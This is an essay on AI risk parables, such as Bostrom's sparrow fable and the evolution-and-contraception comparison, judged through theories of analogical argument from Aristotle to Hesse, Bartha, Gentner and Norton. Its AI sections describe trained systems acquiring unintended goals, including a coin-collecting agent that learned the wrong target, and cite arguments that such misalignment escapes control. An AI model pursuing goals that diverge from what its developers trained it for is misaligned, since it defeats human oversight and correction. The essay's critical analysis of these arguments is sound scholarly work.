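# AI risk parables as arguments by analogy, and how to judge them

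## What the parables say and how an argument by analogy works

An AI risk parable is a short story or extended comparison that makes a point about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Such parables appear in popular books, newspaper columns, teaching material and the forums where safety researchers argue. Some are fables with talking animals, while others compare AI with something that really happened. The writer starts from a case the reader already understands and invites the reader to expect something similar from AI. On its face, then, the parable is an argument by analogy, a form of reasoning that philosophers have studied since Aristotle. Two of the best-known examples are Nick Bostrom's fable of the sparrows and the comparison between training an AI and biological evolution.

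### The sparrows

The philosopher Bostrom opens *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about machines that surpass human intelligence, with *The unfinished fable of the sparrows* (Bostrom, 2014). A flock of sparrows is resting after days of nest-building when one of them remarks how easy life would be with an owl to help. An owl could build nests, look after the old and the young, give advice and watch for the neighborhood cat. Pastus, the elder bird, proposes sending scouts to find an owlet or an egg, though a crow chick or a baby weasel might also do. Only Scronkfinkle, a one-eyed sparrow with a nervous temperament, objects, asking whether they should learn to tame an owl before they bring one home. Pastus replies that taming an owl sounds very difficult and finding an egg will be difficult enough, so they should begin with the egg. The flock flies off, but two or three sparrows stay behind to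 work on taming. They discover that Pastus was right about the difficulty, especially with no owl to practice on, and carry on, afraid that the others will return before they find a way.

The story ends before any owl arrives, and no machine appears in it. The only hint of the intended subject is the phrase "control problem," Bostrom's name for the task of keeping a machine more intelligent than its makers under their control. Readers have to supply the rest, and they don't always succeed. A member of an online *Superintelligence reading group* praised the fable as a clean introduction to AI risk, then tried it out on some acquaintances. Even knowing the book's title, most of them didn't come close to the intended meaning, and they tended to take it for a story about the futility of bending nature to human wishes. This was a casual trial with no numbers attached, but it shows how much of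 the parable's meaning lies outside its text. The newspaper columnist Ross Douthat makes the intended reading explicit in *Fear of an A.I. Pundit*, writing that AI is the owlet already growing in the nest and that the people alarmed about it are still unprepared to tame it.

### Evolution and contraception

The second parable uses real animals. Natural selection favors traits that leave more copies of an organism's genes in later generations. Biologists measure this by inclusive genetic fitness, which counts an organism's own offspring and the help it gives to relatives, who carry many of the same genes. A woman shares half her genes with her child and about a quarter with her full sister's child, so raising two extra nieces to adulthood counts about as much as raising one extra child.

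Natural selection produced humans, yet hardly anyone lives to spread their genes. Soares writes in *A central AI alignment problem* that our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and could not have reasoned about gene copies. When humans acquired abstract thought, they became able to reason about this, but they did not start eating and mating for the sake of their genes. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) adds the example of a sweet tooth, which once led people to scarce nutrition and now makes many of them overweight.

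What has this to do with AI? Engineers do not write a modern AI system's behavior line by line. They train a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of internal numbers called weights, and the usual method is gradient descent. The weights start out random. The network receives an input and produces an output, and the training program measures how far that output falls short of the wanted one. It then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and shifts the weight a little in the helpful direction:

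new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight)

The program repeats this an enormous number of times. The rule uses only the error, not what the network is trying to do, if it is trying to do anything.

The worry is that a network could score well throughout training while acquiring a goal its makers didn't intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such a model misaligned, and gives the example of an AI agent trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward during training, so the process favored neither goal. In the evolutionary analogy, sweetness and nutrition similarly went together until humans learned to manufacture sweet things.

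An early technical statement of the comparison, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), describes evolution as a "base optimizer" that produced brains, and brains as "mesa-optimizers," meaning products of an optimizing process that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. The paper says evolution selects for inclusive genetic fitness only "to a first approximation," and it uses the example to illustrate the *possibility* that a brain's objective differs from evolution's. *Deep Learning for Physicists* draws a similarly modest conclusion, that nothing guarantees a trained model's own objective matches the one used in training.

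Other writers draw a much stronger conclusion. Soares expects that once an AI's abilities start to work far outside its training, its good behavior will "predictably" fail to keep up. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky go further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they use the comparison to argue that developers will almost certainly fail to give an AI inner drives that stay aligned with human well-being outside the training environment. Their example is sucralose, a sweetener with no food value, which satisfies the taste for sugar but not the need that produced that taste. Writers thus use the same few facts about human beings to support "this could happen," "this will happen by default" and "this will almost certainly happen," though those facts cannot support all three claims equally well.

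### The form of the argument

The philosopher Paul Bartha, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), gives the bare form in three lines:

1. Two cases, S and T, are known to be alike in some ways.
2. Q is true of S as well.
3. So Q, or something close to it, is true of T too.

S is the source, the familiar case that the argument starts from, and T is the target, the case it is about. In the evolution parable, the source is the natural selection of human beings, the target is the training of AI systems, and Q is the fact that the product does not pursue what the process selected for. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, so careful versions include the word "plausibly" in the last line.

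The word "plausible" has two meanings, and the encyclopedia entry recommends keeping them apart. Sometimes calling a claim plausible means that it has some degree of probability, higher than it would have had without the analogy. At other times it means only that there is enough reason to take the claim seriously and investigate it, without assigning it a probability. Mathematicians who call a conjecture plausible usually mean the second. From here on, this report uses "plausible" in the second sense and labels claims about probability as such.

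The economist John Maynard Keynes introduced terms for the premises in 1921. The positive analogy is the known similarities between source and target. The negative analogy is the known differences, including both features that only the source has and features that only the target has. The neutral analogy is the features of the source that the target is not yet known to have or lack. Q starts in the neutral analogy, because people wouldn't need the argument if they already knew whether the target had Q.

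A standard example of an argument by analogy comes from the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets may bear life. Reid observed that the planets all go round the sun as the earth does, though at different distances and in different periods, and get their light from it. Some of them turn on an axis and so have day and night, some have moons, and all obey the same law of gravitation. Given these similarities, Reid thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they too have living inhabitants, and claimed "some probability" for the conclusion.

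Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, introduced a way of laying out such arguments in the 1960s: a table with one column for the source and one for the target. With Mars standing in for the planets, Reid's argument looks like this:

| | Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| | takes its light from the sun | takes its light from the sun |
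| | turns on its axis | turns on its axis |
| | is subject to gravity | is subject to gravity |
| | has a moon | has moons |
| Negative analogy | has a year of 365 days | has a year of 687 days |
| Neutral analogy | has air that animals can breathe | not known in 1785 |
| Inferred similarity | supports life | may support life |

(Astronomers found the two moons of Mars only in 1877, so the positive analogy is a little tidier than Reid could have made it.)

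Reading across a row of Hesse's table gives a horizontal relation, which is a likeness or difference between the two domains. For example, Earth and Mars both turn on their axes. Reading down a column gives a vertical relation, which is a connection among features of the same domain. On Earth, sunlight feeds plants and plants feed animals, so there is a causal link between the second row and the last. It is much less clear whether having a moon contributes anything to life. Reid listed horizontal relations and left the vertical ones almost entirely to the reader. Later tests of a good analogy, including Hesse's and Bartha's, depend largely on the vertical relations.

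The AI parables can go into the same table, though people disagree about the entries. In the sparrow parable, the flock corresponds to humanity, the owl to a superintelligent machine, and Scronkfinkle to the people who want to solve the control problem first. Douthat points out a difference that belongs under the negative analogy: the sparrows know what an owl is and can picture what its claws and beak would do to them, whereas nobody has a superintelligence to look at. He concludes that the human Scronkfinkles have a harder case to make, not that their warning is wrong. Q is the harm that an untamed owl would do, which the story never shows. Scronkfinkle predicts that the plan will be the flock's undoing but does not explain how, and readers fill that in from what they know about owls.

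In the evolution parable, natural selection corresponds to gradient descent, inclusive genetic fitness to the error that training reduces, and human beings to the trained network. The parable's defenders concede some differences. Soares grants that humans have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee the difficulty and adjust their training procedures, but he doubts that current proposals make good use of this advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the comparison in their chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For," and the book's online *Resources for Chapter 4* lists the differences between gradient descent and natural selection among the topics the chapter covers. Both sides therefore agree that there is a negative analogy but disagree about whether anything in it matters to Q.

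### Invented cases and factual ones

The sparrows' expedition is invented, whereas evolution actually happened. Aristotle treated this difference as important. In the second book of the *Rhetoric*, a handbook on persuasion, he counts both kinds of case as argument from example but distinguishes between them. A speaker may cite past facts, for example that Darius and Xerxes each crossed the Aegean to attack Greece only after seizing Egypt, so the Greeks should not let the present king of Persia have Egypt. Or a speaker may invent a case, which can be a fable or a brief parallel (*parabolē*, the origin of the English "parable"), as when Socrates compares choosing officials by lot with choosing a ship's steersman by lot.

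One of Aristotle's two fables closely resembles Bostrom's fable of the sparrows, but it also tells how the plan turns out. The people of Himera had made Phalaris their military dictator and were about to grant him a bodyguard. The poet Stesichorus told them about a horse that wanted revenge on a stag and asked a man for help. The man agreed, on condition that the horse accept a bridle and let him mount. The horse never got its revenge and became the man's slave.

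Aristotle thought fables were easier to find than real events that fit the case, since a speaker can always invent one. But he thought real events were more useful for deciding what to do, because the future mostly resembles the past. Orators seem to have shared his preference. Pierzak, in *The Use of Animal Fable in Ancient Oratory*, looked for animal fables in the surviving speeches of classical Athens and republican Rome and found almost none, although the handbooks recommend them. In later anecdotes, the orators Demosthenes and Demades each start telling a fable to a restless crowd. Each breaks off partway and, when the crowd begs for the ending, scolds it for preferring a story to the city's business. Pierzak suspects that later writers invented these anecdotes, and observes that even in them the speakers use the fable to win attention, not to prove anything about the matter in dispute.

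Aristotle also described how an argument from example gets from one case to another. Suppose an Athenian wants to show that war with Thebes would be a bad thing. Thebes fought its neighbors the Phocians, and that was bad for Thebes. So war against neighbors is bad. Thebes is Athens's neighbor, so war with Thebes would be bad for Athens. In symbols, with P for "is a war between neighbors" and Q for "is bad":

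P(S) and Q(S) → for every x, if P(x) then Q(x) → Q(T)

The second arrow is ordinary deduction, given that P also holds of the target. All the risk is in the first, which goes from a single case to a general rule. The evolution parable fits this pattern well enough: selection for reproduction produced creatures that pursue other things, so selecting hard for one thing produces systems that pursue another, so training an AI will do the same. Somebody might establish the middle step without mentioning evolution, for instance by experimenting on trained networks, and the source case would then be unnecessary. Aristotle also recognized an argument from likeness, which goes directly from one case to the other without a general rule. This form is the natural one when nobody is sure what the rule is.

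### Three views of what a parable can do

Immediately after arguing from the earth to the planets, Reid warned readers that people tend to see more likeness between things than there is. Ancient anatomists, for example, seldom dissected human bodies and got a good deal of human anatomy wrong because they relied on the four-footed animals they thought most similar. Reid thought an analogy can lend some probability to a conclusion when there is no other evidence, but that nobody should rely on one when more direct evidence is available.

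People who argue about AI parables tend to follow one part of that advice and neglect the rest. Some think parables can be evidence, because a source case that resembles AI in the right ways gives us a reason to expect the same outcome from AI. Soares reasons like this when, in a dispute over how suddenly AI abilities might jump, he appeals to natural selection as "the one real example of intelligence being developed we have to look at." Others think parables only explain. In their view, the story of the sparrows makes an idea memorable, but any reason to believe the idea has to come from somewhere else. A third group prefers direct argument, because a writer who can state the mechanism, or point to the behavior of actual AI systems, gains nothing from a story about an owl and may mislead people with it. A person can consistently take different views of different parables, for example by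 counting evolution as evidence and the sparrows as illustration.

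## What makes an analogy good: the tests of Hesse, Bartha and others

Anyone who offers a parable as evidence about AI claims that its source case resembles AI in the ways that matter. The oldest view is that overall similarity matters, so the more two cases have in common, the more safely we can argue from one to the other. Aristotle held a version of this view, and David Hume thought that the evidence weakens in proportion as the cases become less similar. Most later tests began as attempts to repair or replace this view.

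### Why counting similarities fails

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill argued that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, the chance is nine in ten that the second shares any further property of the first. He added that we must already know both things well, and for that reason he dismissed Reid's argument about life on other planets.

Bartha raises two objections in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. First, nobody has a principled way to count properties. Mars's orbit around the sun might be one similarity with the earth, or three if we count separately that it is elliptical, in the same direction and in nearly the same plane. Second, people choose the properties in an argument, with advocates picking similarities and critics picking differences, so the properties are not a random sample like balls drawn blindly from an urn.

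Even a fair count of similarities does not help if they have nothing to do with the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave an example that compares swans of the same color with line segments of the same length. Every swan has the same color as itself. If one swan matches a second, the second matches the first, and if the second also matches a third, so does the first. Sameness of length among line segments has the same formal structure. Swans of the same color are often found in groups, but this gives us no reason to expect lines of the same length to cluster, because whatever makes swans flock has nothing to do with those three logical properties. A rule that counted every similarity in an argument's favor would wrongly give this argument some support.

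In *Models, Analogies, and Theories* (1964), Achinstein argued that shared mathematical form is seldom enough to make one theory an analogy for another, and that the analogies scientists actually use depend heavily on physical similarities. He was responding to philosophers who held that an analogy for a scientific theory is simply another theory with the same mathematical form.

Logic textbooks offer guidelines for judging analogies. For example, an analogy is stronger when there are more similarities, and weaker when there are more differences or when we know less about the things being compared. A modest conclusion is easier to support than a bold one, and causal and structural similarities count for more than superficial ones. These guidelines can conflict. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument "not unplausible" because its conclusion was modest, but Mill rejected it because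 Reid knew so little. Textbooks usually also give the sensible advice to consider whether each similarity is relevant, but they don't explain how to tell.

An argument about AI and business shows how little the textbook guidelines settle. LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, compare machine-learning systems with corporations. Both try to maximize something under constraints, and both can end up pursuing a poor stand-in for what society wants. In machine learning, training on examples has worked better than programming with explicit rules, so LaCroix and Bengio suggest that broad legal principles may govern companies better than detailed regulations. They set the two cases side by side, as in Hesse's table, and apply the guidelines. They judge the argument strong because it has many similarities and a modest conclusion, though they say they have not listed any differences.

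With half the table empty, it is hard to tell. We need to know why training on examples works and whether the same reason applies to companies. LaCroix and Bengio's reason is that a trained network can capture a pattern that would take an enormous number of written rules to describe. But training also needs a score that a computer can work out for every output, and they concede that checking whether a company has kept to a broad principle takes human judgment. That difference could matter more than all the similarities in the table, or it could be harmless, and we can't find out which by counting similarities and differences.

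### Hesse's three requirements

Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966) replaced counting similarities with three requirements. The source and target must have observable similarities. The vertical relations in the source, which connect the shared features to Q, must be causal in some scientifically acceptable sense. No essential feature of the source may be known to be missing from the target.

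Hesse's simplest example, which Bartha (2015) sets out as a table in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, is an argument that there might be people on the moon because there are people on the earth. Both are spherical, but only the earth has an atmosphere. If we only counted, the one similarity and the one difference would cancel out. But the argument fails, because air does far more than a round shape to keep people alive. Hesse's requirements give the right answer here for the right reason, though each of them has problems in other cases.

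By observable similarities Hesse meant likenesses that people can notice before they have any theory, as they noticed long ago that an echo resembles a reflection. She contrasted these with formal analogies, in which two systems merely obey equations of the same shape. Electric current in a wire and fluid in a pipe are formally analogous:

voltage difference = current × resistance

pressure difference = flow rate × a constant for the pipe

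Hesse thought that a shared equation could support a prediction only if the things it describes were also alike in some way. The standard objection comes from mathematics, where people often argue by analogy and there is nothing to observe. Physics also provides an objection, because the laws of gravitational and electrostatic force have the same form. A hollow shell of uniform density exerts no gravitational force on anything inside it, because gravity weakens with the square of the distance. The chemist Joseph Priestley knew that a hollow charged sphere likewise has no electrical influence inside it, and in 1769 he correctly suggested that electrical force follows an inverse square law too.

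The causal requirement rules out mathematics again, since a proof is not a cause. It also rules out Benjamin Franklin's famous analogy between lightning and the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. In 1749 he listed twelve particulars in which they agree, including that both give light of the same color, move swiftly and crookedly, pass through metals, make a crack, kill animals, melt metal, set fire to things and leave a smell of sulfur. Pointed metal attracts the laboratory fluid. Franklin did not know whether it attracts lightning, but since the two agreed wherever he could compare them, he thought they probably agreed in this as well, and he called for an experiment. He knew of no causal link between the twelve particulars and the attraction to points, but they reliably went together in the laboratory, and that was a good reason to try a lightning rod.

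I think Franklin's long list supported his analogy because it made it reasonable to suspect that lightning and the laboratory fluid were the same stuff, in which case they would share their other behavior too. His case may seem to show that counting similarities works, but twelve similarities of the swan-and-line kind would have given no reason to suspect that two things were the same stuff.

Hesse illustrated the ban on essential differences with the theory of heat. Heat flows from hotter places to colder ones much as a fluid flows, and the comparison helped physicists develop the theory of heat conduction. But a fluid is conserved, so what leaves one place arrives at another. In Hesse's view, the analogy became unacceptable once physicists discovered that heat can turn into mechanical work and so is not conserved. The problem with the word "essential" is that whether a difference matters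 depends on the conclusion somebody wants to draw, while Hesse's requirement applies to the comparison as a whole, before anyone has drawn a conclusion from it. A flat rectangle and a solid box, for example, differ fundamentally, yet mathematicians can argue from one to the other about which proportions enclose the most.

Hesse's requirements were still a large improvement on counting similarities. Under them, a long list of similarities can provide no support, and a single difference can defeat the analogy. But they don't provide a way to identify which features matter for a particular Q.

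### Analogies meant to persuade

Hesse based her requirements on examples from science and expected difficulties in extending them to other subjects, such as religion. She also described a kind of analogy that they don't fit at all, such as "a father is to his child as the state is to its citizens." Nobody uses this comparison to discover a fact about states, since speaker and audience already know what fathers, children, states and citizens are. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) explain in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* that Hesse thought it was meant to persuade. It transfers no causal relation from source to target, but draws attention to moral consequences, perhaps that citizens owe the state obedience, or that the state owes them care.

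We can still criticize such comparisons. Suppose a father may demand obedience because small children can't look after themselves. Most citizens are adults who can, so that reason doesn't carry over to the state. The link in the source is a justification here, but we can still ask what it depends on and whether that holds in the target.

Courts do this routinely. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. The court reasoned that the manufacturer owed her reasonable care because carelessness could foreseeably hurt her and she had no chance to examine the contents first. A later court applied the same principle to engineers whose negligent repair caused a lift to collapse, since the differences between a lift and a bottle of ginger beer were irrelevant to it. Another court refused to apply it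 to a workman injured by a defective crane. The original decision depended on the woman having no chance to examine the contents, but the workman had been able to examine the crane and even knew about the defects.

A parable can be of both kinds. The story of the sparrows contains a prediction that bringing home an untamed owl will end badly, and advice that the flock should learn to tame owls first. A reader might accept one and reject the other.

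### Bartha's two conditions

Bartha's test starts from the vertical relations, as the judges did. His first condition, prior association, requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and Q. The connection may be a cause, a proof, an explanation, a function that something serves, or a reliable correlation. Whoever offers the argument has to spell the connection out, which reveals the critical features, meaning the features of the source that the connection depends on. The second condition, potential for generalization, requires some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target.

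In *Norton's material theory of analogy*, Bartha (2020) turns the second condition into two checks. At least one critical feature must have a known counterpart in the target, and none may be known to lack one. If the argument passes both, its conclusion is plausible, meaning that it deserves investigation.

His favorite illustration is the pair of shapes that embarrassed Hesse's third requirement. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, we might guess that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To judge the guess, we begin with the proof for rectangles. Call the sides x and y. The perimeter is fixed, so the two sides add up to some constant c, and y = c − x. Then:

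area = xy = x(c − x) = cx − x²

The slope of this expression is c − 2x. At the maximum the slope is zero, so x = c/2, which makes y = c/2 as well. The rectangle is therefore a square.

The next step is to list what the proof used. It used the facts that the area is the product of the sides and that both sides count equally toward a fixed total, so choosing one side determines the other. It also used a theorem from calculus for finding the maximum of a function of one variable.

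Finally, we look for a counterpart to each of these in the box. Its volume is the product of its three edges. Its surface area is fixed, depends on each edge in the same way, and determines the third edge once we have chosen two. Calculus has a matching theorem for quantities that depend on two variables. Every item on the list has a counterpart, and none involves the difference between two dimensions and three that had seemed essential, so the conjecture about the cube is plausible.

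The conjecture is also true. If the edges are x, y and z, and a is half the surface area, then xy + yz + zx = a, which gives

volume = xyz = xy(a − xy)/(x + y)

Setting the slopes in the x and y directions to zero gives a = x² + 2xy and a = y² + 2xy. So x = y, and substituting that into the formula for the surface gives z = x = y. The analogy was useful before anyone worked this out, because it led to a guess that was worth trying to prove.

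Removing the lid from the box introduces a critical difference. Length, width and height no longer count equally toward the surface, because the lid's area depended on length and width but not on height. The proof about rectangles relied on the sides counting equally. (If a farmer fences only three sides of a field because a river closes the fourth, the rectangle with the largest area for a given length of fence is twice as long as it is wide.) So the argument for the cube fails, and its conclusion is false for open boxes, since the roomiest one with a given surface is only half as high as it is wide. An open box is much more like a closed box than a closed box is like a rectangle, yet the argument fails when the lid is removed and still works when a dimension is added.

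To apply the test, somebody has to decide which feature of the target corresponds to which feature of the source, and there can be more than one candidate. Bartha matches the rectangle's perimeter with the box's surface area in the encyclopedia entry, but in the 2020 paper he writes of the box's perimeter, which would most naturally mean the total length of its edges. The cube has the largest volume either way, but in a less tidy subject the choice could change the conclusion. Bartha imagines an advocate presenting the argument to a polite but moderately skeptical critic, who may challenge the match, the connection in the source, or both.

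Outside mathematics the connection can be quite weak. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds as remedies for spasms when he noticed that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had been seen to do. He guessed that meperidine might kill pain as morphine does, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it does. The two drugs had similar chemical structures and the same effect on the tails of mice, and no important difference between them was known. This was enough to justify testing meperidine on rats, but not giving it to patients.

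Bartha uses a thought experiment to explain why passing these checks makes a conclusion worth investigating. If you knew no more about rectangles than you now know about boxes, the claim about the square would be an unproved guess. It would be unwise to dismiss that guess, because you might later find a proof, as people in fact did. You are in the same position with the cube in every respect that matters, so you shouldn't dismiss that guess either.

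My main worry is that the test is easiest to pass when we know least. An argument fails only if somebody *knows* of a critical difference, and people who know very little about the target will know of very few. Reid's argument could pass in 1785 because nobody could say whether Mars had air that animals could breathe. Now that astronomers know it doesn't, the argument fails for anything that breathes as we do. Bartha allows in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that his conditions may be too permissive. A parable about a future AI that nobody has built benefits from the same ignorance as Reid's argument, so a reader should discount it accordingly.

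### Shared structure

The psychologist Dedre Gentner offers a different test, based on studying how people understand comparisons. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) starts from the remark that a battery is like a reservoir. People take this to mean that both store energy and release it to power something else. It doesn't matter to the comparison that both may be cylindrical, or that they differ in size and color. People ignore the properties of the individual objects and carry over the relations between them.

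People don't carry over every relation in an analogy. When physicists compared the atom to the solar system, people understood that the nucleus is more massive than the electron, as the sun is more massive than a planet, but they did not conclude that the nucleus is hotter. Gentner explains this by systematicity, her term for people's preference for carrying over whole systems of connected relations. Mass, distance, attraction and orbit belong to one such system, in which changing any of them alters the others. For example, if the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would go round the planet. Heat is not part of that system, so people don't carry it over. On this theory, an analogy is better the more such structure the two domains share.

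This account describes well how people interpret analogies, but it is flawed as a measure of how far an analogy supports its conclusion, because the score goes up with each matching relation, whether that relation helps to produce Q or to prevent it. For example, the planetary scientist Christopher McKay argued that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Mars is freezing today, like Antarctica, but was probably warmer about 3.5 billion years ago. A test that rewards shared structure will therefore favor life on Mars now over life on Mars then. Yet the Antarctic microbes survive in spite of the cold, which hinders life, so the analogy should give more support to life on the warmer, early Mars.

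Gentner's current position is more guarded. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, treats finding the shared structure and evaluating the result as separate steps. The inferences must be consistent with the structure, must not contradict what we already know about the target, and should be relevant to the reasoner's goal, if there is one. These requirements are sensible, but they don't settle the Martian case, because the conclusions that Mars has life today and that it had life long ago both satisfy them. To rank the two, we need to know what cold does to microbes. Some psychologists argue for this reason that causal analogies need their own mental process, while Gentner and others think a single process handles every kind of analogy.

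Her survey also describes a 2015 experiment in which the psychologists Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino asked people who had seen popular films such as *Jurassic Park* to argue for a course of action in a new situation by comparing it to something. Each situation had the same underlying structure as one of the films. When it also resembled the film on the surface, 70 percent of the participants thought of the film and used it, compared with 30 percent when it did not. This matters for parables because people often think of a comparison for its surface resemblance, and may miss a more instructive one.

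### Norton's local facts

The philosopher John Norton thinks the search for a general test is a mistake. In *The Material Theory of Induction* he argues that every good argument by analogy rests on a particular fact that applies to both the source and the target, and that we should look for that fact and check it.

Norton's clearest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw bright points appear in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, then grow and eventually join the lighted part. He remarked that on earth, too, the sun lights up the mountain peaks before dawn while the plains below are still dark. Norton reconstructs the argument without an analogy, although it looks like a textbook example of one. In both cases, the dark patches are shadows, which opaque objects cast in straight rays of sunlight. By geometry,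 a bright point beyond the edge of the light must then stand above the surface, and its distance from the edge shows how high. Galileo calculated that the tallest mountain was four miles high. Instead of the earth, he could have used a person's head turning toward a lantern, since the tip of the nose lights up first. The only real risk in the argument was the assumption that the patches were shadows.

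According to Norton, scientists settle doubts about an analogy by investigating the covering fact. His example is the physics of the atomic nucleus. In the 1930s physicists began to treat the nucleus as a drop of liquid, held together by something like surface tension. The textbook by John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf lists three likenesses between nucleus and drop and two serious differences, one of which is that particles in a nucleus obey quantum mechanics whereas molecules in a drop behave classically. Blatt and Weisskopf calculated what the model implied and compared it with measurements, instead of weighing one list against the other. The fit was poor for the energy levels of excited nuclei but good for fission, the splitting of a nucleus, so the same analogy was reliable for one conclusion and unreliable for another. In the case of fission, the model implies that a nucleus is stable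 only if the square of its number of protons, divided by its total number of particles, is below about 42. The figure for the most common kind of uranium is between 35 and 36, close enough to the limit that we should expect it to split fairly easily, as it does.

Norton finds the alternatives unconvincing. He points out that requiring a causal connection doesn't rule out false conclusions. Sound waves and water waves both need a medium to travel through, so physicists inferred that light needs one too. The connection between a wave and its medium was clearly causal, but the medium for light doesn't exist. He thinks Hesse and Bartha keep adding conditions to a general scheme that will never fit every case, so someone always has to use unaided judgment to decide what the conditions don't settle.

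In reply, Bartha agrees that no universal rule exists, says he never meant to provide one, and accepts Norton's account of Galileo. But he objects that in many good analogies the covering fact isn't available when people need it. A general theorem about figures in any number of dimensions covers both the square and the cube, though people can find the guess about the cube reasonable without knowing the theorem. Anyone who did know it wouldn't need the analogy. In such cases people learn the covering fact at the end of the inquiry, if at all.

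He also gives an example from nineteenth-century physics of an analogy that failed. A hot gas gives off light only at certain frequencies, and some physicists suspected that its atoms vibrate like tuning forks, in which case the frequencies should stand in whole-number ratios. They had no independent evidence that atoms behave this way and were hoping to find out whether they do. The idea failed, and quantum theory eventually explained the frequencies quite differently, but Bartha thinks the idea was plausible at the time and that Norton's theory cannot explain why.

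I find this reply convincing for the early stages of an inquiry and much less so for the later ones. Before anyone can study the target properly, people have to decide which guesses to pursue, and Bartha's checks help them decide. Once they can study it, Norton's advice is better, and the source case matters less and less. Much of the disagreement among the three views of parables is about where the study of AI stands between those two stages.

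### Analogies that suggest research

Some analogies serve to suggest a way to investigate something, not to support a conclusion about the target or merely to persuade. In August 2026 Ratti and Zuchowski called this purpose generative and added it to the two they found in Hesse, predictive and persuasive.

One of their examples is the physicist George Gamow's work after the discovery of the structure of DNA in 1953. Gamow treated the relation between DNA and proteins as a code-breaking problem, asking how a message in an alphabet of four letters (the bases of DNA) translates into one with an alphabet of twenty (the amino acids that make up proteins). The comparison gave biologists a question to work on and methods from cryptography and computing, though it did not predict the answer. Other generative analogies fail. In the 1860s Lord Kelvin championed the idea that atoms are something like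 vortices in a fluid, and the research it inspired is now largely abandoned. We hear about Kelvin's failure because he was famous. As Ratti and Zuchowski observe, scientists seldom write up the research strategies they drop, so nobody knows how often such analogies succeed.

Their main case is an analogy between machine learning and medicine, which the philosopher Alex John London drew in 2019. Doctors prescribe drugs based on observed associations, often without a theory of why the drugs work or a clear view of the mechanism. Machine-learning systems also rely on associations, lack an underlying theory and are hard to see into. Doctors deal with these gaps through clinical trials, so perhaps something similar could make machine learning dependable. Ratti and Zuchowski develop this into a proposal. Researchers testing a drug gradually work out the dose, the patients and the outcomes for which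 it is useful. Developers could gather similar information about an AI system: the conditions under which they built it and expect it to work, how they measured its performance, and what it is for. A hospital could then check whether its circumstances are similar enough before relying on the system.

This may not be a different kind of analogy. They say it is partly because they define a predictive analogy very strictly, as one in which the shared properties logically imply the further one, and the success of clinical trials doesn't follow logically from our ignorance about drugs. By Bartha's looser standard, we could treat "something like clinical trials would work for AI" as an ordinary conclusion and test it. Trials work for poorly understood drugs because they compare outcomes directly, without requiring anyone to know the mechanism, and nothing prevents a similar comparison for AI systems.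 A critic might then ask whether it matters that developers keep updating their software, while a drug molecule stays the same between the trial and the pharmacy.

The label is still useful because it stops us from crediting an analogy for the wrong thing. A parable that prompts somebody to run a good experiment has been valuable, even if it would have made a poor argument. But the experiment could have come out either way, so if we end up believing something about AI as a result, the experiment is our reason for believing it.

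### Questions to ask of a parable

These accounts differ, but together they suggest six questions to ask of any AI parable:

1. What exactly is Q, and how strongly does the writer assert it? A parable may also be offering advice or suggesting research, and then it needs judging as that.
2. What connects the shared features to Q in the source, and how do we know?
3. Which features does that connection depend on? Which of them does AI have, which does it lack, and about which does nobody know?
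4. Does anything about AI work against Q that was absent from the source, or the other way round?
5. Is there a general fact that covers both cases, and could somebody test it on AI systems directly?
6. Are there other source cases, about as good as this one, that point to a different conclusion?

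## The view that the parables carry evidence

The comparison with evolution has the best claim of any AI parable to be evidence, because its source case really happened. Soares called it "the central analogy" in 2022, and it is also central to the fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky had already used the idea in his 2007 blog post *Thou Art Godshatter*, where he imagined an Evolution Fairy who designs human beings and asked why she gave them any motive except spreading their genes. If that were their only motive, grandmothers would babysit until they became a burden and then kill themselves.

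### Why human beings might tell us about AI

Zack Davis put the case for evolution into the mouth of a fictional pessimist, Doomimir, in the 2024 dialogue *The Standard Analogy*. Doomimir tells an optimist called Simplicia that he has empirical evidence about AI. When it turns out to be human evolution, she complains that she has been hearing this analogy for fifteen years and was hoping for research on actual AI systems. He answers that evolution is "our only example of an outer optimization loop producing an inner general intelligence." The outer loop is a process that keeps making small changes and retaining the ones that score well, and the inner intelligence is a mind that can then solve all sorts of problems by itself. AI companies seem to be trying to do the same thing. Doomimir admits that natural selection and gradient descent differ, but he doesn't think the differences are "relevant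 to the morals I draw." (A reader who shares his general outlook found him a slightly unfair portrait, though a helpful one.)

The differences between evolution and AI training might not matter because both processes blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior, as Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their book. The animal's or network's aims affect these processes only through its behavior.

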